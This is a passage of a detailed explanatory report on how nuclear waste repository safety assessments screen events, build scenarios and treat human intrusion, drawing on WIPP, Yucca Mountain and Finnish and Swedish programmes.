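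This reply is convincing for an eruption that throws ash into the air. It is weaker for magma that enters the tunnels and damages waste packages without reaching the surface, because water could later carry the waste away. A later proposed version of the NRC's own rule, quoted by DOE, lists groundwater among the places where a volcanic event could release radioactivity. DOE's licence application left volcanic activity out of the groundwater calculation, as Nevada had expected, but included earthquakes and early package failures. The text of the rule published by FindLaw still contains both classes.

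### Splitting an event until it disappears

Analysts can defeat a probability limit, on purpose or by accident, by defining events narrowly. Suppose an event has a probability of 3 in 10,000 over the first 10,000 years, three times the limit. An analyst divides it into ten variants that cannot occur together, perhaps by size or location, each with a probability of 3 in 100,000:

10 × 0.00003 = 0.0003

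Each of the event's ten variants has a probability below 0.0001, so the analyst drops them all. The assessment then leaves out the event, even though splitting it into variants did not change its likelihood.

Dividing events more finely can lead analysts to screen out much more likely ones. Swift and colleagues warn against treating earthquakes as 10,000 separate events, one for each year. Analysts who screened year by year would drop an earthquake with a 50% chance of happening in 10,000 years, because its chance in any single year is only about 7 in 100,000.

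Some splitting has to be allowed, because the probability of an event often depends on its size. Swift and colleagues give the example of meteorites. Small ones arrive more often but have no effect on the repository, so analysts can drop them for low consequence. Those large enough to affect it are much rarer, and analysts can drop them if they can show that the probability is low enough. This is legitimate as long as they add up the probabilities of all the damaging sizes before comparing the total with the limit. Swift and colleagues recommend a "reasonably coarse" scale for such arguments, which leaves much to the analyst's judgement.

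In an early guide, staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called it inappropriate to define a category narrowly in order to reduce its probability. Their example was a category limited to underground sheets of magma no more than 2 kilometres long. Analysts might drop that category and every similar one as too unlikely, even though volcanic activity as a whole was likely enough to keep. The NRC's later *Review Plan for Safety Analysis Report* tells reviewers to check whether the Department of Energy defined an event too narrowly and wrongly excluded it, and to repeat the check for combinations of events.

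Neither document gives a test for how narrow is too narrow, and such a test would be hard to write. According to another report published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, there is no unique way to define a scenario, and the choice depends considerably on subjective judgement.

DOE's work on criticality shows how to split an event more safely. The catalogue had 16 entries on criticality, covering different locations and causes, and analysts divided these further by how the fuel, water and other materials might end up arranged. DOE stopped analysing a group of arrangements only if its probability was at most one-hundredth of the regulatory limit. It then estimated the probability of criticality for the remaining groups and compared the total with the limit.

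The factor of 100 gives good protection if there are few discarded groups, but more than 100 groups, each just under the cut-off, could together exceed the limit. DOE says the cut-off ensures that no single discarded group could contribute significantly, which is a weaker guarantee than one about their sum. Even so, DOE did more than the review plan required. For the initial screening, the plan requires separate probabilities of criticality inside the packages, near them and further away. This creates the splitting problem on a small scale, because three figures just below the limit could add up to almost 3 in 10,000.

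### Sweden's screening without a threshold

In its 2004 check against the NEA database, SKB judged entries by relevance and used no numerical cut-off. This is only partly comparable with the American projects, because SKB was deciding what belonged in its catalogue, a step that comes before deciding what to leave out of a calculation.

SKB set no numerical threshold, so an analyst could not screen out an event by splitting it into variants that each fall below one. But critics who questioned SKB's judgement that severe mishaps were improbable also had no agreed figure to test it against. At Yucca Mountain, a critic who added up the variants of an event and got 3 in 10,000 could show that DOE had broken a rule.

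In practice the American number makes less difference than it seems to. DOE made qualitative arguments for most of the WIPP entries it dropped as improbable, so a critic of those decisions would also have been arguing about geologists' judgement.

### Entries that matter only together

Adding up probabilities deals with variants of a single event, but not with different entries that make each other worse. For example, one process might slowly open a path through the rock while another corrodes the canisters early. When analysts test the first process alone, the canisters in the model are intact, so nothing escapes. When they test the second alone, the rock holds back whatever leaks. Both processes look harmless, so the analysts drop them. They build scenarios only from the remaining entries, so nobody examines the two together.

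Small effects can also accumulate. If 20 entries would each raise the dose by 2%, an analyst could reasonably call each one insignificant, but together they would raise it by about 49% if the effects multiply. Gas at WIPP, for example, comes from several sources. In 2019 the Department of Energy brought back one it had earlier dropped, the breakdown of brine by radiation, because it was no longer an insignificant part of the total.

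The Sandia team handled one such case well in its 1982 demonstration. The team dropped the scenario in which a minor fault occurred alone but kept the fault in several combinations with other events.

Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were aware of the problem. In an early guide, they told reviewers to check whether DOE, when it dropped an entry for low consequence, had considered linked effects such as the earthquakes and fault movements that accompany volcanic activity. The NRC's later review plan puts this check under the screening of combinations of events. This is late in the process, because an entry already dropped will not be in any of the combinations.

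The rule is ambiguous about whether entries should be judged separately or together. It requires DOE to evaluate entries in detail if the results "would be significantly changed by their omission", which could mean the omission of all of them at once. DOE generally applied the rule to one entry at a time, but it also considered the criticality entries collectively because a chain reaction requires several things to go wrong.

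The obvious way to test whether entries dropped for low consequence matter in combination would be to put them all back into the model at once and see whether the dose changes. The review plan's screening criteria do not require this test. It would be difficult, because analysts dropped some entries to avoid modeling them, and the result would be hard to interpret if beneficial entries cancelled out harmful ones. Testing pairs would be more practical. A hundred dropped entries make 4,950 pairs, too many to study in detail, but analysts could start with pairs in which each entry weakens a different barrier.

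## How the remaining entries become scenarios

DOE kept 88 of the roughly 240 entries on its WIPP list, going by the totals in Galson and colleagues. Of these, 67 apply even if nobody disturbs the repository, and 21 matter only if people later drill or mine there. Before choosing scenarios, analysts have to work out how the entries affect one another. For example, corroding metal produces gas, and the gas pressure helps determine how much waste a later borehole would bring to the surface.

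### Mapping the influences

Tosoni and colleagues illustrate this with a simple disposal system described by twelve entries. Five describe the buffer, the clay packed around the canister: its water content, density, temperature, swelling pressure and hydraulic conductivity (how easily water flows through it). Three describe the canister: the heat it gives off, the pressure on it and its condition. The other four are the climate, the flow of groundwater, the groundwater's chemical composition, and the release of radioactivity to the surface.

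An influence diagram of this system has a node for each entry and an arrow from each entry to whatever it affects. Some arrows form loops. For example, flowing groundwater can wash clay out of the buffer, and the resulting cavities change the flow. A longer loop runs from groundwater flow to the clay's water content, then to its swelling pressure, then to its hydraulic conductivity, and back to the flow. Such loops are one reason the Sandia team did not rely on event trees.

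An interaction matrix holds the same information in a grid. Every entry has a row and a column, and the cell where row i meets column j records how entry i affects entry j. Twelve entries give 12 × 11 = 132 cells, leaving out the diagonal. Filling in a matrix makes people consider every pair, whereas an arrow missing from a diagram is easy to overlook. But the work grows quickly, and the 88 entries that DOE kept at WIPP would need 7,656 cells.

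The analysts also have to estimate how strong each influence is, using either a physical model or the judged probability of one state given another. Analysts in Sweden's SITE-94 project compared their influence diagram with a flowchart of the available computer models and matched each arrow to a model. An arrow without a match was an influence that the specialists believed in but could not yet calculate. Tosoni and colleagues recommend this comparison to other programmes, and it seems one of the more useful checks in the procedure because it can reveal such gaps.

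The map also shows which entries the scenarios need to vary. Suppose a model calculates the canister's condition from the groundwater's flow, the groundwater's composition and the pressure on the canister. The analysts then need to vary only those three. If each of the four entries has four possible states, there are 64 combinations to examine instead of 256.

### Starting from entries or from failures

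Analysts working bottom-up start with the entries and follow their effects. They might assume a glacial climate, work out what it does to the groundwater and then to the buffer, and see whether any radioactivity reaches the surface. Analysts working top-down start with a safety function, a job a barrier must do, and suppose the barrier fails to do it.

Whether a function has failed depends on numerical targets. Tosoni and colleagues give five for their example, taken from Finnish and Swedish documents.

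| Property | Target |
|---|---|
| Density of the buffer | 1,800 to 2,050 kg/m³ |
| Hydraulic conductivity of the buffer | at most 10⁻¹² m/s |
| Swelling pressure of the buffer | 0.2 to 15 MPa |
| Temperature of the buffer | −4 to 100 °C |
| Pressure on the canister | at most 45 MPa |

At the limit for hydraulic conductivity, a pressure gradient of one metre of water per metre of clay would push only about 0.03 millimetres of water through the buffer in a year. If groundwater washed away enough clay to reduce the density to 1,750 kg/m³, the buffer would miss its density target. The analysts could then no longer assume that the buffer was working and would have to calculate what happened next. Radioactivity would not necessarily have escaped, since the canister might still be intact.

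The term "top down" has two meanings in this field. Tosoni and colleagues use it to mean supposing that the buffer has lost density and looking for mechanisms that could have caused it. Kuhlman and colleagues use it to mean working forward from a failure to its consequences, for example by assuming that a container fails early without saying why. Looking for causes may show that a failure has no plausible cause. Following the consequences can cover a failure whose cause nobody has thought of, so it is one of the few parts of the procedure that can partly compensate for an incomplete list. The analysts still have to think of the failure itself and assume when it happens and how severe it is.

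Neither bottom-up nor top-down construction works well alone. In a 2019 example from VTT, a Finnish research centre, ten uncertain factors with four levels each have 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. VTT says that bottom-up attempts usually become top-down because of the amount of work. But Kuhlman and colleagues warn that analysts who start from failures may consider only those they already expect. Almost all national programmes therefore combine the two methods. They build the base scenario from the entries, so that it describes the whole system, and create most of the alternatives by assuming that one or more safety functions fail.

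Finland's rules require both. According to VTT, the scenarios must account for processes inside the repository, defects in the barriers, outside influences such as climate, and combinations of these. STUK also requires three kinds of scenario: a base scenario in which every target is met, variant scenarios in which one or more safety functions perform less well, and disturbance scenarios for rare events. These events must include rock movements, a medium-deep water well, and a core drill that hits a waste package.

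### Counting combinations at WIPP

As in the Sandia demonstration, n yes-or-no events give 2ⁿ scenarios, so two events give four and 20 give more than a million. If DOE had treated all 88 of its remaining WIPP entries this way, it would have had about 3 × 10²⁶ scenarios.

DOE avoided this by asking which entries could open a new path out of the repository or greatly change an existing one. It found no natural event likely enough to include. The only candidates left were future mining and deep drilling on the site, under assumptions that the regulator had largely fixed. This gave four cases:

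| | No drilling into the waste area | Drilling into the waste area |
|---|---|---|
| **No mining on the site** | undisturbed | E |
| **Mining on the site** | M | ME |

If the two events are independent, their probabilities give the probability of each case. With a made-up 20% chance of mining and 50% chance of drilling, the undisturbed case would have a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The probabilities of M, E and ME would be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and all four add up to 1.

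In the mining case, M, the ground sinks over the mine and changes how fast water moves through the Culebra, a water-bearing layer of rock above the repository. In that case, contaminated brine could reach the Culebra only through the sealed shafts. In ME, which adds drilling, a borehole could carry brine there more directly, and the effects of mining might then carry it off the site faster. Galson and colleagues point out that every process in ME also appears in the other cases. DOE still needed to calculate ME because mining and drilling together could move radioactivity faster than either would alone.

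DOE then split the drilling case according to what the drill hits below the waste. The rock beneath the repository contains isolated pockets of brine under high pressure. In an E1 event, a borehole passes through the waste and into one of these pockets; in an E2 event, it passes through the waste without hitting one. The E1E2 scenario covers futures where several boreholes enter the same waste panel (a group of disposal rooms) and at least one is an E1. Brine can then rise through one hole, flow through the waste and leave by another, a path that neither type of borehole creates by itself. Applying the same split to ME gives eight cases in all: undisturbed, M, three with drilling alone and three with drilling and mining.

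The split is sensible, but a yes-or-no tree handles boreholes poorly because their number, timing and positions all matter. DOE classified two E1 boreholes in the same panel as E1E2, although no E2 event had occurred. If modelling showed that little brine would flow between two holes, DOE could treat them as separate E1 and E2 events. The scenario boundaries therefore depended partly on the results of the calculations.

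High-pressure brine might also result from operators pumping water underground at a nearby oilfield. The National Research Council's *Improving Operations and Long-Term Safety of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2001) describes the Hartman scenario, in which a leaking injection well opens a brine-filled fracture just above or below the repository. Later, someone drills through the repository into the fracture, and brine floods the waste.

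According to the National Research Council, the WIPP assessment took this scenario into account, but it has no separate branch in DOE's tree. DOE had dropped most nearby human activities expected in the near future, other than potash mining, because their consequences would be small. The Hartman scenario is a good test of such decisions because the leaking well does most of its damage only if someone later drills in the wrong place.

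### A few chosen futures or thousands of sampled ones

Tosoni and colleagues divide assessments into "pluralistic" and "probabilistic". In a pluralistic assessment, experts choose a small number of scenarios and try to show that the radiological consequences stay below the legal limit in all of them. One scenario from Olkiluoto combines a slowly growing hole in a canister, a nearby fracture that carries water, erosion of the buffer's surface and brackish groundwater. In this scenario, water can travel between the inside and outside of the canister after 1,000 years.

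In a probabilistic assessment, analysts give each uncertain event a probability distribution and have a computer sample thousands of possible futures. They try to show that the average dose or release is below the limit and that the chance of exceeding it is acceptably small. WIPP combines sampling with a fixed tree. Experts and regulators settled the main branches, and DOE then sampled details such as when disruptive events occur.

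At Yucca Mountain, DOE considered six kinds of disruptive event: early failure of waste packages, early failure of the shields above them, magma entering the tunnels, a volcanic eruption, earthquake shaking and movement along faults. These could have given 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Instead, DOE added up seven terms:

expected dose ≈ dose with no disruptive event + Σ (pₖ × average extra dose from event k)

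Here pₖ is the probability that event k happens at least once. To estimate the average extra dose, DOE sampled only futures in which the event happens. This avoids the common problem of missing rare events. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance and an analyst draws 10,000 futures at random from all possible ones, there is a 37% chance that none of them includes it.

Addition is valid only if the effects of the events can be separated. Tosoni and colleagues note that DOE's method rests on assumptions that guarantee this. A reviewer should examine those assumptions closely, because an interaction between, for example, an earthquake and packages that had already failed would not appear in the sum.

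The computer may also have to repeat the sampling many times, each time picking new values for uncertain physical quantities, such as the corrosion rate, and using them to draw a set of futures. With 100 sets of values and 1,000 futures for each, the models have to run 100,000 times. Analysts often simplify the models to make this possible.

The choice of approach can change whether a repository passes. *Nuclear waste repository as a scenario problem* (Leinonen, Rasilainen and colleagues, 2021) gives a Finnish limit of 0.1 millisieverts a year for the most exposed group. Suppose a scenario with a 1% chance would give a dose of 5 millisieverts a year, and all other futures would give almost nothing. The repository would fail if every scenario had to meet the limit, but it would pass a test based on the average dose, which is about 0.05 millisieverts a year, unless the regulator considered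 a 1% chance of exceeding the limit too high.

Sampling explores different times and combinations better than a short list of chosen scenarios does. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Scenario Development Methods and Practice*, the record of a 1999 workshop, most programmes calculated a few fixed conditions and tested one or several possible times for an event. If they tested only one, it was usually the most pessimistic. But sampling can give a false impression of coverage, because the thousands of futures vary only the factors for which somebody wrote down a distribution, and those distributions often come from expert judgement. With a short list, readers can at least see how few futures the experts considered.

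### Which countries do what

In a 2018 review, Tosoni and colleagues classified ten assessments as pluralistic and four as probabilistic. The table below omits two of the pluralistic assessments, one from Japan and one from South Korea.

| Country | Expert-chosen scenarios | Sampled futures |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | SITE-94 (1996), SR-Site (2011) | |
| Finland | TILA-99 (1999), Olkiluoto (2012) | |
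| France | Dossier 2005 | |
| Switzerland | Kristallin-I (1994) | |
| Canada | Deep Geologic Repository (2011) | Nuclear fuel waste programme (1998) |
| United Kingdom | Drigg (2002) | Dry Run 3 (1993) |
| United States | | WIPP (1996), Yucca Mountain (2008) |

Tosoni and colleagues conclude that the probabilistic approach lost the popularity it had in the 1990s and that Yucca Mountain is its only recent example. The table supports this less strongly than it seems to. Canada's 1998 assessment was for spent fuel, but its 2011 assessment was for less radioactive waste. Drigg, in Britain, is also a low-level waste site. These countries may therefore have changed methods as much because the type of facility differed as because they lost confidence in sampling.

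Later practice in the United States also counts against the conclusion. DOE has had to renew WIPP's certification since 1996, and the regulator's criteria require curves showing the probability of exceeding various levels of release. Finland still fits the classification, since STUK's 2018 rules call for base, variant and disturbance scenarios. The 2024 international review by Kuhlman's group, *Scenario development for safety assessment in deep geologic disposal*, lists both sampling and "bounding" as common approaches. In bounding, analysts check the worst of a group of similar scenarios and treat the milder ones as covered.

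The regional pattern has exceptions too. Participants at the 1999 workshop learned that German specialists had sampled the time, place and amount of brine flowing into a repository. The classification is best read as a description of 14 documents, as it is a poor guide to views across a whole country.

### "What if" cases

Kuhlman and colleagues use the term "what if" scenarios for those so unlikely that analysts do not expect them to happen. For example, analysts might calculate the dose if several barriers failed early and at the same time. They typically leave these scenarios out when they combine results into an overall measure of risk, and a repository does not necessarily break the rules if the dose in one of them exceeds the limit.

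These cases are useful because the analyst doesn't have to say how a failure would happen or how likely it is. If the dose stays low after the buffer and the shaft seals have both failed, a reader has less reason to worry about unlisted causes of such failures. An AI developer could similarly assume that its monitoring software misses everything an agent does, and ask what else would prevent harm.

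However, an applicant can easily benefit from these cases whatever the result, by presenting a low dose as evidence that the repository is robust and dismissing a high one as hypothetical. Regulators could reduce this problem by having the applicant state in advance what it would do if the dose were high, such as strengthening a barrier or studying how the failures might occur together.

### STUK's criticism and a proposed test

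In its review of Posiva's 2012 safety case, STUK remarked that the Olkiluoto scenario work might not be fully comprehensive. Tosoni and colleagues take this to mean that the scenarios did not necessarily cover every way the important factors could change and affect each other. STUK (2015) still found the analysis sufficient for a construction licence and generally up to the international standard of the time, but asked Posiva to clarify its safety arguments and methods and to reduce the uncertainties about the barriers.

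Posiva had to submit a safety case again when it applied for an operating licence, and the review took longer than planned. According to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*, STUK blamed deficiencies in the documents and the extent of Posiva's updates, and it had found uncertainties whose effect on long-term safety still needed analysis. Posiva was due to answer STUK's latest requests for clarification in early 2026, and STUK's assessment later that year was favourable. News reports do not make clear whether Posiva changed how it chose scenarios in response to the original remark.

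Tosoni and colleagues propose a more definite standard, which is to cover every scenario in which a barrier misses a performance target. They argue that no radiological harm can follow if all the barriers meet their targets, so leaving out the scenarios in which they do cannot change the conclusion about safety.

A small example shows how this could save work. The pressure on a canister has six possible values, from 5 to 60 MPa, and the canister meets its target as long as some copper remains. More pressure can only do more damage. The analysts simulate 60 MPa first, then 50, then 40, and find that the copper survives at 40. They can infer that it also survives at 30, 20 and 5, so they need three simulations instead of six.

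The proposal improves on asking experts whether their scenarios are "representative", because a critic can refute a claim of comprehensiveness by finding one omitted scenario that misses a target. Tosoni and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal would be harder to apply to a full repository, where analysts might not identify all the targets and a higher value of a variable might not always be worse. In their table of targets, for example, the buffer's density, swelling pressure and temperature each have a lower and an upper limit, so analysts would have to search from both ends.

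The standard also excludes any scenario in which every property is only just within its target. For example, the buffer could be at its lowest permitted density and its highest permitted temperature while the canister was under 45 MPa of pressure. Leaving this scenario out is safe only if the people who set the targets allowed for such combinations. The standard would miss a way of failing for which nobody set a target, too. Comprehensiveness therefore depends less on the list of scenarios and more on the list of targets, which is at least shorter and easier to review.

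Experience at Olkiluoto suggests that targets alone are not enough. Tosoni and colleagues based their proposal on an approach that STUK had recommended and Posiva had used in its 2012 safety case. STUK's remark about comprehensiveness was about that same safety case.

The 1999 workshop recommended several simpler checks, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Analysts can compare their scenarios with the list of entries, with the scenarios in other countries' assessments and with the concerns of local people, and ask whether the set explores the uncertainties in every barrier. The participants also noted that most methods, formal or informal, produce broadly similar scenarios. This is only partly reassuring, because the specialists share many of the same lists and habits. The main advantage of a formal method is that outsiders can see how the analysts arrived at their scenarios and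 where they might have gone wrong. In Finland, outsiders will have repeated opportunities to check this, because the holder of an operating licence must update its safety case at least every 15 years, according to Leinonen and colleagues.

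## How human intrusion was reduced to prescribed scenarios

Six of the eight WIPP cases include a drill passing through the waste. The EPA had prescribed most of the assumptions in advance, so DOE did not choose how often this would happen. Geologists can use the record preserved in rock and salt to judge how a site may behave over the next 10,000 years, but there is no such record of future drilling, and the history of drilling is short. Regulators have therefore set assumptions about drilling by rule, though not all in the same way.

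### Two questions from Congress

When Congress ordered new safety standards for Yucca Mountain in 1992, it asked the National Academy of Sciences whether guards and other oversight could keep people out of the repository, and whether scientists could predict the probability that somebody would break into it within 10,000 years. The Academy's committee answered no to both questions in *Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995).

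The period is longer than recorded history, and the committee saw no basis for relying on any institution beyond a few centuries. It was almost as doubtful about written warnings. Some monuments and inscriptions have lasted thousands of years, but nobody knows how many have disappeared, and often only scholars can read the ones that survive. A marker might attract curious people once everyone had forgotten what it marked. The committee still wanted markers because it expected them to do more good than harm in the near term.

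An analyst predicting how often people will drill would have to know which materials those people will want and how they will search for them. Remote sensing might replace exploratory drilling, which would make today's drilling rate far too high an estimate of future drilling. The rate could also be too low if another mineral became valuable. The committee accepted that analysts can count past boreholes very well, but called the relevance of the count "doubtful".

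The risk from intrusion is its frequency multiplied by its consequences, so it cannot be calculated without the frequency. The consequences are easier to estimate, because modellers can calculate the releases moderately well once somebody has specified when the drilling happens and what the drillers do. The committee therefore proposed to assume that a borehole had gone through a waste canister into the aquifer below, and to calculate how much worse the repository then performed. It recommended that the resulting conditional risk, meaning the risk if the drilling happens, should not exceed the limit for an undisturbed repository.

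A stylized scenario like this removes the need to estimate the chance that a drill hits a canister, that the drillers notice, or that a sign stops them.

The committee wanted the regulator to choose the scenario after public consultation. It gave its reasons when discussing a related problem, how to describe the people who might later drink contaminated water. If the applicant described them, others would suspect it of choosing assumptions to get the result it wanted. The committee also opposed using many such scenarios, because the regulator and the applicant would then have to claim that they had covered all reasonable futures, a claim it considered indefensible. It therefore settled for a benchmark for human behaviour instead of trying to cover every possibility.

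It expected the benchmark to be of limited use at Yucca Mountain. Such calculations are most useful for comparing sites, for example to avoid one with valuable minerals underneath, but Congress had already told DOE to study only Yucca Mountain.

### One borehole at Yucca Mountain

The EPA adopted the proposal in EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001). The current text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human-Intrusion Standard*, requires DOE to make six assumptions:

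- People drill into the repository once, while exploring for groundwater.
- The borehole goes directly through a degraded waste package and into the uppermost aquifer below.
- The drillers use the techniques that are now common for groundwater exploration in the region.
- Nobody seals the hole carefully, and natural processes gradually change it.
- Only radioactivity that escapes because of the intrusion and travels down the borehole to the aquifer counts.
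- Unlikely natural events do not add to the release.

The EPA deliberately did not specify how waste gets out of the broken package and down the borehole, so nobody could run the calculation from its rule alone. The NRC's *Human intrusion scenario* fills part of this gap by specifying that no solid particles of waste fall into the borehole and that only water carries radioactivity down it.

Some of these assumptions are pessimistic, since a real borehole might miss every package and a careful crew would plug it. Others are optimistic, such as the assumptions that there is only one hole and that no waste falls down it. The resulting scenario is neither a worst case nor a best estimate, and the National Academy of Sciences had warned against reading its own version as either.

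DOE must also assume that the drilling happens at the earliest time a waste package would be so degraded that drillers could go through it without noticing. The resulting dose to the same hypothetical person as in the main assessment must stay below 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years after disposal, and below 1 millisievert a year after that. The first limit is within the 0.1 to 0.3 millisieverts a year that countries typically allow for high-level waste disposal. The second equals the usual international limit on a person's yearly dose from all human-made sources combined, excluding medicine.

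DOE assumed that intrusion would occur 200,000 years after disposal, according to *Human Intrusion Scenarios for WIPP and YMP* (Stein, 2020), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories. The stricter limit therefore has no effect on the intrusion test, because no intrusion happens while it applies. By the assumed date, decay would have removed about 99.7% of the original plutonium-239 (half-life about 24,000 years) but only about 6% of the neptunium-237 (half-life 2.2 million years).

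The EPA's original rule, issued in 2001, would have made the test weaker still. It set no numerical limit on doses received after 10,000 years and required DOE only to report them in its environmental impact statement, so DOE could not have failed the test with an intrusion at 200,000 years. The EPA added the limit of 1 millisievert in 2008.

DOE ran the calculation 9,000 times, combining each of 300 sets of values for uncertain physical quantities with 30 samples of chance outcomes: which kind of package the drill hits, how much water seeps down, and where the water enters the aquifer. It then averaged the results. Every run assumed one prescribed borehole at one date, so the sampling did not test whether assuming a single borehole was sensible.

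### Drilling and mining at WIPP

At WIPP the EPA assigned a probability to intrusion, an approach that the National Academy's committee rejected. DOE must assume that people drill at random times and places, at the average rate for the surrounding Delaware Basin over the 100 years before the application. Galson and colleagues quote the EPA's defence that although future drillers may want different resources, the present rate can still provide an estimate of how often they will drill.

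DOE also assumes that drilling methods stay the same, including the width of the holes and the fraction that crews plug. It need not consider what anyone does with a borehole after drilling it, such as pumping in fluid to force out oil. More generally, the EPA requires DOE to assume that present conditions will continue. DOE used this rule to exclude geothermal drilling, tunnelling, changes in farming, the growth of cities, new technology and human-caused climate change.

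The rule for mining is simpler. In each century there is a 1 in 100 chance that miners remove all the valuable mineral from the site, and they can do so only once. DOE relies on active control of the site for the first 100 years, which leaves 99 centuries. The chance that mining happens in at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.63

The chance of mining is therefore about 63%. If the EPA had prescribed 1 in 1,000 instead, it would be about 9%. The prescribed probability largely determines how often mining appears in the assessment. Under the rules, DOE may also limit the effects of mining to changes in how easily water flows through the rock.

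These probabilities help determine whether WIPP complies with the EPA's limit on the total radioactivity that may escape in 10,000 years. Stein describes intrusion as the main way it could escape. A separate limit on the dose to an individual, also 150 microsieverts a year, applies only if nobody disturbs the repository.

### The drilling rate since 1996

Because the drilling rate is based on the previous 100 years, it changes whenever DOE updates the record. EPA (2025) reviewed DOE's request to use two replacement panels at WIPP, which would bring the total to 12. In its own calculations, EPA used the latest deep-drilling rate, 153.4 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years, compared with 99 in DOE's 2019 assessment. The rate in the first application, in 1996, was less than a third of the latest one (at most about 51).

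At the 1996 rate, a given square kilometre would get a deep borehole at most about once every 200 years, compared with once every 65 years at the latest rate. Part of the increase since 2019 comes from changes in how DOE counts deep wells rather than from new wells. DOE used to treat wells of unknown depth as shallow until it had complete information, and now counts a share of them as deep. It has also lowered the threshold for a deep well from 2,150 to 2,104 feet.

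The EPA measures releases in units scaled to its limits. The probability of a release above 1 unit must be less than 1 in 10, and the probability of one above 10 units must be less than 1 in 1,000. The table gives the average release at each of these probabilities in four calculations.

| Calculation | Boreholes per km² in 10,000 years | Release at 1 in 10 (limit 1) | Release at 1 in 1,000 (limit 10) |
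|---|---|---|---|
| DOE, 2019 assessment | 99 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| DOE, 12 panels | 99 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| EPA's revision of the 2019 assessment | 99 | 0.17 | 1.77 |
| EPA, 12 panels | 153.4 | 0.26 | 1.97 |

The EPA's revision of the 2019 assessment changed several of DOE's assumptions about chemistry and about how crews plug boreholes, and the releases more than doubled. The last row adds the new drilling rate and a few smaller changes. The release at a probability of 1 in 10 then rises by 55%, almost exactly as much as the drilling rate. That makes sense because most of the release at this probability is waste that the drill cuts or the drilling fluid washes from the sides of the hole, and more holes bring up more of it. The release rises by only 11% at a probability of 1 in 1,000, where brine that comes up under pressure matters more.

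All four calculations meet the limits, and the EPA approved the panels. But the margin at 1 in 10 is less than a factor of four, so if releases kept rising in step with drilling, a further fourfold increase in drilling would use it up. The drilling rate assumed for the next 10,000 years has more than tripled in under 30 years, which is good evidence for the National Academy's view that nobody can forecast the frequency. It also shows an advantage of the WIPP rule, which makes DOE revisit the assumption when the evidence changes. At Yucca Mountain, the assumption would remain a single borehole however many wells people drilled nearby.

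### Guidance outside the United States

International guidance relies less on numerical limits for intrusion. In Publication 122, on geological disposal, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) advised that its dose and risk constraints do not apply to inadvertent intrusion. If someone intrudes while the site is still overseen, the authorities at the time should assess the exposure and take protective measures. The commission has since issued guidance for surface and near-surface sites. AFOMP's *ICRP Publication 159 on Radiological Protection in Surface and Near Surface Disposal* (2026), a notice from a federation of medical physicists, describes advice on exposures people may face after an intrusion beyond what the designers planned for.

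More than 20 countries took part in HIDRA, an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) project on human intrusion. According to the IAEA's *Human Intrusion in the Context of Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, participants worked on scenarios, societal factors and protective measures from 2013 to 2015, and on practical use and national examples from 2016 to 2018. *Role of Human Intrusion in Decision-Making for Radioactive Waste Disposal* (Seitz, Kumano and colleagues, 2016) summarised the first phase. Like the American regulators, the participants recommended assuming present-day habits and technology. They divided the time after closure into three periods. Accidental intrusion is impossible while guards control the site, and extremely unlikely while records and markers survive. After that, analysts should assume that people know nothing of the hazard.

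For a deep repository, an applicant may not have to show that the doses after an intrusion meet any limit. Analysts use the calculated doses to look for ways to make intrusion rarer or less harmful, and the HIDRA participants built a large database of such measures. They agreed that no measure should make the repository less safe in other respects. For waste near the surface, where somebody digging a basement might reach it, the calculated doses often determine which waste a site may accept.

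National practice varies within this guidance:

- In Germany, Seitz and colleagues cite the government's 2010 safety requirements as an example of rules that already treat protection against intrusion as part of optimising the design.
- In Finland, STUK prescribes some of the events, including the core drill and the water well mentioned earlier. Smith, Molinero and colleagues (2013), in *Human Intruder Dose Assessment for Deep Geological Disposal*, a working report published by Posiva, looked at doses to the intruders themselves. They noted that countries had cooperated on methods for near-surface sites but not for deep ones.
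- Swedish regulators and the waste company SKB worked together on future living conditions as early as 1989. Seitz and colleagues refer to that work when they suggest describing possible societies by their level of development.

If intrusion scenarios are used only to improve the design, a developer can calculate a high dose, conclude that no reasonable change would lower it, and go ahead. With a dose limit, the same result would stop the project, or at least have to be argued over. The argument against a limit is that every deep repository concentrates dangerous material in one place, so a drill that hits it will expose somebody whatever the design. A limit on that dose could rule out deep disposal altogether, even though depth is one of the best protections against intrusion.

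### Futures that the rules leave out

In the early 1990s Sandia asked panels of outside experts to imagine how future societies might disturb WIPP, and to design markers that would warn them. Detlof von Winterfeldt reviewed the work on intrusion for the National Academy's committee in 1994, in a draft that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published. The review covers archaeological digs and unconventional kinds of mining as well as ordinary exploration for minerals and oil. WIPP's rule allowed DOE to leave out archaeological digs because none take place there at present. This reasoning is odd because archaeologists would have little interest in the site until it was old.

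At Yucca Mountain, assuming an unchanged future affects the result. The EPA found that drillers would probably need special equipment, such as a different drill bit, to get through an intact waste package. Drillers with today's ordinary tools would notice the obstacle, so the scenario places the intrusion after the package has corroded. If better drills became common in a few centuries, a crew might go through a package much earlier, when it held far more radioactivity.

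Several commenters on the EPA's proposal thought the scenario unrealistic, because anyone looking for water would drill in the valleys, not on the crest of the mountain. Others thought intrusion so unlikely that the test was useless, and some wanted more than one borehole. The EPA agreed that the area has few resources and that drillers would probably choose the valleys. But it replied that nobody could rule out intrusion on scientific grounds, and that the comments didn't give it enough reason to depart from the National Academy's advice.

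The request for more boreholes deserved a fuller answer. The National Academy's committee presumed that the effects of several holes would often add up, but it acknowledged exceptions. At WIPP, for example, brine can rise through one borehole, cross the waste and leave by another. A test with one hole cannot reveal such a path. Prescribing a second case with two holes would not have required anyone to predict the future.

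The two American rules also differ over waste that a drill brings to the surface. This waste makes up most of the release at WIPP at the higher probabilities, but the Yucca Mountain rule excludes both it and the dose to the drilling crew. The EPA reasoned that these exposures depend on the drilling and would be much the same however well the repository contained its waste. Excluding them is a sensible way to test a design, but a member of the public who reads that the repository passed its intrusion test may not realise that the test left out the people most likely to be hurt.

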